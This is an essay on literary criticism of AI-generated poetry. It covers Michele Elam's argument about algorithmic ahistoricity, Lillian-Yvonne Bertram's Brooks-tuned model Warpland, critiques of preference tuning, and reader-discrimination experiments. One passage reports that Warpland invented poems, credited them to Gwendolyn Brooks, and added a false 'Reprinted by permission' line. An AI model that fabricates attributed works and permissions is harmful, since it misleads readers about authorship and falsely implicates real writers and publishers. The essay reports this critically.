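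GPT-3 had no such menu, so the criticism needs adjusting before it applies to poems. A prompt that asks for verse in the style of Maya Angelou can work like a menu, because her name evokes a set of features (the refrain, the defiance, the rhymed quatrains) much as "Latino" evokes a face. But a large training set also contains arguments about what race is and who gets to define it, and a language model can learn from them. The model therefore has more to draw on than a drop-down list, and its output depends heavily on what the user asks for. Racial formation also gives Elam a reason to care about the poems even if they are bad, because if categories are made partly by representing people, a million machine-written "Black poems" would help to make the category.

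### Artists who choose the data

Stephanie Dinkins built *Not the Only One*, her talking sculpture, from the oral histories of three generations of her family. This avoids the first stage of the loss, because Dinkins knows who told each story and the stories come from one family instead of from strangers who wrote in English. The model still learns by predicting words, so if *Not the Only One* keeps any of the family's history, prediction alone does not destroy history. The problem would then be gathering text in bulk without recording where it came from.

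Elam would hardly see this as a refutation. In a note to "Signs Taken for Wonders", she lists Dinkins among the artist-technologists she admires. She also lists Rashaad Newsome, whose humanoid *Being* is a storyteller, or "AI griot", that disobeys commands and uses gestures from Black queer vogue dance. Newsome found the usual training data too limited, so he drew on archives that include African American vernacular.

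Lillian-Yvonne Bertram's *A Black Story May Contain Sensitive Content* is closer to an experiment. Bertram compared the standard GPT-3 with Warpland, a version they had trained further on the work of the Black poet Gwendolyn Brooks and named after her "Warpland" poems. According to Reason's *'AI Bullshit' Makes Poets Mad*, Bertram had been experimenting with language models since 2018. The manuscript won a chapbook prize in 2023, which drew immediate complaints online, and was published in February 2024.

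Both models received the prompt "tell me a Black story". Thomas Hobohm, who reviewed the book in "The Limits of Artificially Intelligent Poetry" for Cleveland Review of Books, found that the standard model produced clichés of suffering and uplift. In one story, an inner-city family loses a member to a drive-by shooting, overcomes its grief, and goes on to lead "happy and successful lives". Warpland's answers were longer and more political, and in one, the reader is told to "go where the fight is really being fought". Only the extra training differed, so the text used to train a model can change the kind of Black story it produces. This is evidence against any claim that GPT-3 could only flatten such stories. It is weaker evidence of how often GPT-3 would avoid doing so, since Bertram was making a book and did not have to print typical outputs.

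Warpland also made up poems and credited them to Brooks, adding the line "Reprinted by permission of Harper & Row". In a real anthology, that line records an agreement between a publisher and an editor. Here there was no agreement and no poem by Brooks. The program printed the line because it often follows her poems, copying the style without the circumstances behind it. Hobohm thought this problem ran through the whole book, and that without Brooks's political vision, the parts of her style that Warpland managed to copy were "hollow, boring".

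Most of the history in the book comes from Bertram. Another of their prompts begins "This poem has been banned because of the word 'jazz'", which recalls the banning of Brooks's "We Real Cool" in some schools. Bertram knew about the ban, as will many of their readers, but Warpland could continue the sentence without any information about it. The book supports Elam on this point, because getting something other than clichés from GPT-3 required both further training on Brooks's work and a poet who understood the history.

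### Describing a history and writing out of it

Early chatbots were often poor at literary and musical history. Ms. Magazine's *ChatGPT* (2023) describes the broadcaster Karen Hunter asking ChatGPT how the blues singer Bessie Smith had influenced the gospel singer Mahalia Jackson. It produced a short biography of each woman but could not discuss the connection. Leading models now handle such questions well. They can explain who "you" is in "Still I Rise", what was happening in the United States when Angelou wrote it, and how critics have read it since. These models are no longer ahistorical, if that means having no access to a poem's setting.

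Elam has a possible reply in another note to "Signs Taken for Wonders", where she separates two meanings of "context". Engineers mean the words near a given word, while she means the social situation in which people use words on one another. She credits conversations with Manning and another Stanford colleague, Surya Ganguli, for helping her with the distinction. A better model has more context in the engineers' sense, including any number of accurate sentences about segregation, but it has no place in the situation those sentences describe. Nobody has lied about the model in a history book or expected it to lower its eyes, so it isn't answering anyone when it writes "I rise".

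The reply can't mean that a writer must have lived through the events. Toni Morrison was born in 1931 and based *Beloved* on a newspaper story about a woman who had escaped slavery in the 1850s. She had to learn about that world from documents, as a model does. But as a Black American, she also had a place in the history that followed, and she wrote for readers who were still living with the consequences of slavery. That is a real difference between Morrison and a program, but it may not show in the words.

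Power takes nearly the opposite view in a doctoral thesis at Lancaster University, arguing that AI writing can replicate every quality of human writing. He and Elam could both be right, because a generated poem could match Angelou's in every quality a reader can point to and still not be an act of defiance. Similarly, the permission line in Warpland's output is word for word what a publisher would print, but it is false because Warpland generated it and no one had given permission.

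Elam can hold this position however well future models write verse. But the position makes her main example much less important. If the loss comes from who is speaking and to whom, it would have been just as great even if GPT-3's imitation of Angelou had been superb, and the faults she found in the poem are evidence only about GPT-3.

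## How scholars responded, and what later tests of AI poetry show

Few scholars seem to have replied directly to Elam's essay. Study notes on Knowt suggest that students read it, but the later works closest to it do not cite it. Hua and Raley's *Optimization Is Not All You Need* (2026) omits it, although Rita Raley co-edited the issue that included Elam's essay. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* also omits it, yet complains that people outside the humanities rarely read or cite humanities work on AI. That may be why computer scientists overlook Elam, but it can't explain why other humanities scholars do.

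In these works, scholars therefore argue along similar lines to Elam, with no sign that they took the idea from her. The works are still a useful check on her essay because they deal with much newer models than GPT-3.

### Error and invention

Hua and Raley come closest to Elam's argument. Minh Hua works at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with labeled data and human ratings. They begin with a distinction that Elam's essay needs, between mathematical optimization and "optimization culture". Mathematical optimization is unavoidable, they say, because training a model means lowering a loss. They object to optimization culture, the assumption that value consists only of improvement on measures chosen in advance. Elam doesn't separate lower prediction error from effortless products and saved labor. The distinction lets Hua and Raley accept that engineers need a loss function while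 denying that it amounts to a theory of language.

They follow this culture through each stage of building a model. Training on next-word prediction gives common phrasing more weight than rare phrasing. In decoding, when the model picks each token, companies usually set it to avoid the least likely ones. In preference tuning, a second program called a reward model learns to predict people's rankings as a single score, and developers then train the language model to score highly. Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing finished models, then become targets themselves. Data sets from twelve institutions account for more than half of all data set uses in machine learning research, according to a survey that Hua and Raley cite.

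Part of the argument about preference tuning is mathematical. The usual method rewards a high score but penalizes the model for moving away from its untuned version. The best compromise between the two is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the untuned model gave to a text *y*, $r(y)$ is the text's reward score, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the untuned model would continue a poem with a plain line nine times out of ten and with a strange one the tenth time. If the plain line scores 1, the strange line scores 0 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the weights become 0.9 × e² = 6.65 and 0.1, and the strange line's share falls from 10% to about 1.5%. A line to which the untuned model gave no probability at all stays at zero, however much people might have liked it. Hua and Raley conclude that the method is conservative by construction: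 a model can cheaply stop writing what people rarely write, but pays a ruinous price for writing what nobody has written.

In the same example, if raters instead prefer the strange line by the same margin, its share rises to 45%. The formula has no bias against strangeness, so much depends on the raters' taste. Paying for originality hasn't obviously helped, though. Hua and Raley describe a 2026 competition called Unslop, which offered $10,000 for the best fiction by an AI working without human editing. By the entrants' own accounts, the entries converged on the clean, restrained prose of a writing workshop.

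Hua and Raley's central claim is that a program can measure surprise by calculating exactly how improbable a phrase is, but no one can tell from that number whether the phrase is a mistake or an invention. Their examples are a made-up legal citation and the herd of four-horned unicorns that GPT-2 placed in the Andes in 2019. In April 2026, they gave GPT-2's unicorn prompt to Claude Opus 4.7, which responded that unicorns are mythological.

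They are right about probability. James Wright's "I have wasted my life" is the converse case, an invention made of entirely predictable words. But they go too far when they say that the mathematics of alignment cannot distinguish an invented citation from an invented unicorn. A reward model scores the answer together with the prompt, so it can learn that raters punish an invented case in a legal brief and enjoy an invented animal in a story. Their narrower claim is much stronger. A reward model trained on past preferences can judge a departure only by those preferences, so it will miss work that changes people's idea of what is good. Editors miss such work too. Hua and Raley reply that people could argue with the old judges of language, and that literary history is full of successful appeals, but that no one can argue with a score. A writer can still appeal, but only to the company, which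 can retrain its reward model.

Hua and Raley undercut Elam's title on one point. They accept that Georges Perec was doing a kind of optimization when he wrote his novel *La Disparition* without the letter *e*, because he was searching for sentences that met a strict criterion. For them, the important difference is that Perec's arbitrary rule forced his prose away from ordinary usage, while raters' preferences pull a model's prose towards it. This position is easier to defend than the claim that poetry will not optimize, since it allows for poets who count syllables.

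The two essays also disagree about where the damage happens. Elam criticized GPT-3, which had no preference tuning, and blamed the way training strips texts of their history. Hua and Raley are fond of untuned models. They think the narrowing mostly came later, with tuning, and they set aside questions of racial bias. One of their examples is a GPT-2 sample in which a character called Lisbeth promises that the narrator "will do whatever I say". The sample breaks off soon after the narrator confesses to wanting to go home. Hua and Raley interpret Lisbeth's orders as a reward signal. They argue that readers can return to a text that merely stops, as this one does, but have no reason to return to one that a tuned model has neatly ended. Elam also values writing that makes readers return to it. But Hua and Raley chose the sample themselves, and they grant that untuned models could be dull as well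 as wild, so their reading is better evidence of what good readers can do with a fragment than of GPT-2's superiority.

### Requests to AI researchers

*Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, by Lauren Klein of Emory University and seven co-authors, makes eight claims about generative AI and proposes a next step for each. They first posted the paper in February 2025 and revised it in January 2026.

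Several of the requests concern the loss of setting that worries Elam. Klein and her co-authors want developers to record the source, date, genre and author of each text in a training set, and they recommend "data essays" that explain how a collection came about and what it leaves out. They also ask researchers to stop pursuing a representative data set, which they consider impossible, to describe the perspective their data reflects instead, and to consider first whether a small model would do. The literary scholar Ted Underwood and others are working to train a model only on nineteenth-century writing in English, so that they can run counterfactual experiments on the past. Such a model could still blend Byron with Longfellow, as GPT-3 did for Gwern, but it couldn't mix in a phrase from 1990.

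The first of the eight claims is that models make words but people make meaning. It draws on the French critic Roland Barthes, who held that a text's meaning depends on the reader's interpretation, not the author's intention. This poses a problem for Elam's best remaining argument, that a program which writes "I rise" is answering nobody. If readers can find meaning without identifying a speaker, they can also find it in a machine's version of Angelou. Klein and her co-authors do not go that far. They add that meaning also arises from place, time and social relations. In their example, a scholar analyzing *Constab Ballads* (1912), by the Jamaican-American poet Claude McKay, has to learn his version of a historical Jamaican dialect and know something of Caribbean history, American literature and Black studies.

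The last group of requests is about working conditions. AI researchers should bring humanities scholars into a project at the start, credit them as co-authors, write their pay into grants, and give them a place in the leadership of any initiative that claims to deal with history or culture, partly because humanities researchers teach more and earn less. Anyone who makes claims about poetry or novels should at least cite one or two people who study them. A funder could check compliance with these requests more easily than with another recommendation, that researchers identify their role in the mechanism of capitalism.

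In January 2025, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, interviewed Elam on his podcast. According to the episode notes of Behind the Tech (2025), they discussed her father's career as an astronautics engineer, the cultural status of the arts compared with technology, and the place of social and ethical questions in an engineer's education. Scott also described a trip to Japan, where he had seen advanced technology alongside centuries-old crafts. The invitation reversed the roles of five years earlier, when Microsoft employees in Seattle had explained machine writing to literary scholars. But the notes do not mention Elam's essay, so they do not show that Scott was responding to it. Elam may reach more technologists through her teaching. She told Stanford Momentum that her students want to know what ethical design looks like when they arrive as "lowly interns" at Apple or Google.

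### What readers can tell

While scholars argued about literary value, other researchers tested whether readers could tell AI poems from human ones. In the best-known experiment, Brian Porter and Édouard Machery (2024) showed 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a well-known poet and five that GPT-3.5 had written in that poet's style. The readers, who were not experts, were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Readers also rated the AI poems higher for beauty and rhythm. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

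It did mark a change from most earlier experiments with GPT-2, in which readers correctly guessed whether a person or AI wrote a poem between 50% and 66% of the time and generally preferred the human poems. One of those experiments, by Nils Köbis and Luca Mossink (2021), has Maya Angelou's name in its title.

Critics of Porter and Machery objected to their choice of poets and readers. The Friday Poem's *Outflanking Instapoets, blowing trumpets, and the revenge of the humanities* lists the ten poets, who range from Chaucer, Shakespeare and Samuel Butler to Sylvia Plath and Dorothea Lasky, and remarks that somebody could write another essay on the selection. Chaucer's English is more than six hundred years old, and a modern reader who prefers an imitation of it may simply be glad to understand the words. Critics also objected that the readers were non-experts, who preferred the poems they could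 follow at once and then took that preference as a sign that a person had written them. People who read a lot of poetry may be bored of clichés and enjoy working to understand something difficult.

Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, ran a comparable test in Czech, which makes up less than 1% of typical training text. They cut 16 published poems at a natural break, asked GPT-4.5 for another stanza of each, and compared its stanza with the poet's own. They did not edit the results or pick the best, because they wanted the kind of low-effort verse they expect to flood the internet. Each of 126 native speakers judged 16 stanzas and never saw both versions of the same one. The judges correctly told human from AI stanzas 45.8% of the time overall, 51.4% for nonsense verse and 40.2% for contemporary poems.

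Readers who noticed no difference would be right about half the time. These readers were wrong in three cases out of five, so they probably noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. They rated GPT-4.5's contemporary stanzas as more serious than the poets' and much more sensible (2.5 against 1.6 on a five-point scale), which suggests that they took good sense as a sign of a human author.

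One of these poems, Marie Iljašenko's "The Jellyfish Museum", is an anti-war poem in free verse. Two old acquaintances meet among tanks of luminous jellyfish, and the dead jellyfish may allude to a war memorial outside the museum. GPT-4.5's stanza rhymed and turned the meeting into a romance in which time stops when two people look into each other's eyes. This is a small case of what Elam calls algorithmic ahistoricity. Many readers of such stanzas would not have known that anything was missing, and it was hard for them to tell because the experiment also showed the poets' stanzas without the rest of their poems.

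The ratings depended much more on who readers thought had written a stanza than on who really had:

| Average rating | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Liking, by actual author | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Liking, by presumed author | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Imaginativeness, by actual author | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Imaginativeness, by presumed author | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Marklová and colleagues can't tell whether readers marked a stanza down because they suspected a machine wrote it, or suspected a machine because they disliked the stanza. Confident readers guessed no more accurately than hesitant ones. People with a background in poetry did no better than those without one, though only eight participants were professionals.

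In *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) chose readers with more training and put far more work into the poems. They gave GPT-4 a poetry workshop in Hebrew, with fourteen sessions of about two hours each over seven months. In each session they introduced a principle, such as avoiding clichés, had GPT-4 write drafts, criticized them and asked for revisions. GPT-4 then summarized the principle for use in later sessions. Its parameters never changed, so everything it "learned" was in the text it received. It produced the name Naomi Efron when they asked it to choose one, and a commercial publisher has published a collection under that name. The poems are in free verse because the workshop failed to teach GPT-4 the rhyme and meter of classical Hebrew poetry.

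In the test, 50 humanities students and graduates each read six poems, three by leading Israeli poets and three by the program, and heard a professional reader perform them. They judged the poets' poems to be human 54% of the time and the program's 52% of the time. With so few judgments, the real gap could be anywhere from 18 points in the poets' favor to 14 in the program's. The researchers had also chosen the program's poems partly to avoid near-duplicates, so the participants couldn't see how repetitive its work was. Across the whole collection, words for voice, silence and sound form the largest group the researchers counted, which recalls the echoes and whispers that Walsh and colleagues found throughout GPT-4's English verse.

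This experiment could fit Elam's argument fairly well. The machine's first book took seven months and saved nobody any labor. Much of the work in the sessions was the slow criticism and revision that she thinks product designers want to remove. People did that work, and trained readers could not tell the resulting poems from human ones.

### Preference and value

The experiments are good evidence against the belief that readers can tell when no person wrote a poem, or that a machine's verse is bound to disappoint them. They provide much less evidence about literary value, and Tohar and colleagues state that their test does not show that the two sets of poems have equal literary value.

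One problem with the experiments is that they measure almost the same thing that preference tuning optimizes for. In both, people read a short text once and record a judgment. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 had all gone through such tuning, so pleasing readers on a first reading shows that the training worked. Elam objects to the measure itself, and she would have predicted that the Czech readers would like sensible stanzas.

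Still, Elam can't dismiss readers altogether, because there would be little reason to believe in the value of difficult poems if it never showed in anyone's response. It ought to show in what people reread, memorize, or send to a friend after a funeral. None of these three experiments followed up with readers a month later. One that did, using whole poems and including some experienced readers, could count against Elam's argument in a way that a single reading can't.

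Humanities scholars disagree about how much should depend on such results. In 2024, Seth Perlow questioned defenses of poetry that rest on what models lack. Each time his friends in the poetry world name something missing from AI verse, they are making a prediction that a better model may prove wrong. Elam's criticism of GPT-3's Angelou poem has the same weakness wherever it depends on faults in the verse.

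The poet Lindsay Turner, writing in May 2026, expects AI poems to become indistinguishable from human ones, and objects to them on other grounds. Showing that readers cannot tell the difference would not refute this objection, because Turner already expects that. But anyone who makes the objection has to explain why a reader who loved a poem should think less of it after learning that a program wrote it. For "Still I Rise", Elam answers that the poem accuses somebody of something, and that there is no accusation without a speaker. It is harder to see what the answer would be for a poem that accuses no one, such as one about jellyfish.
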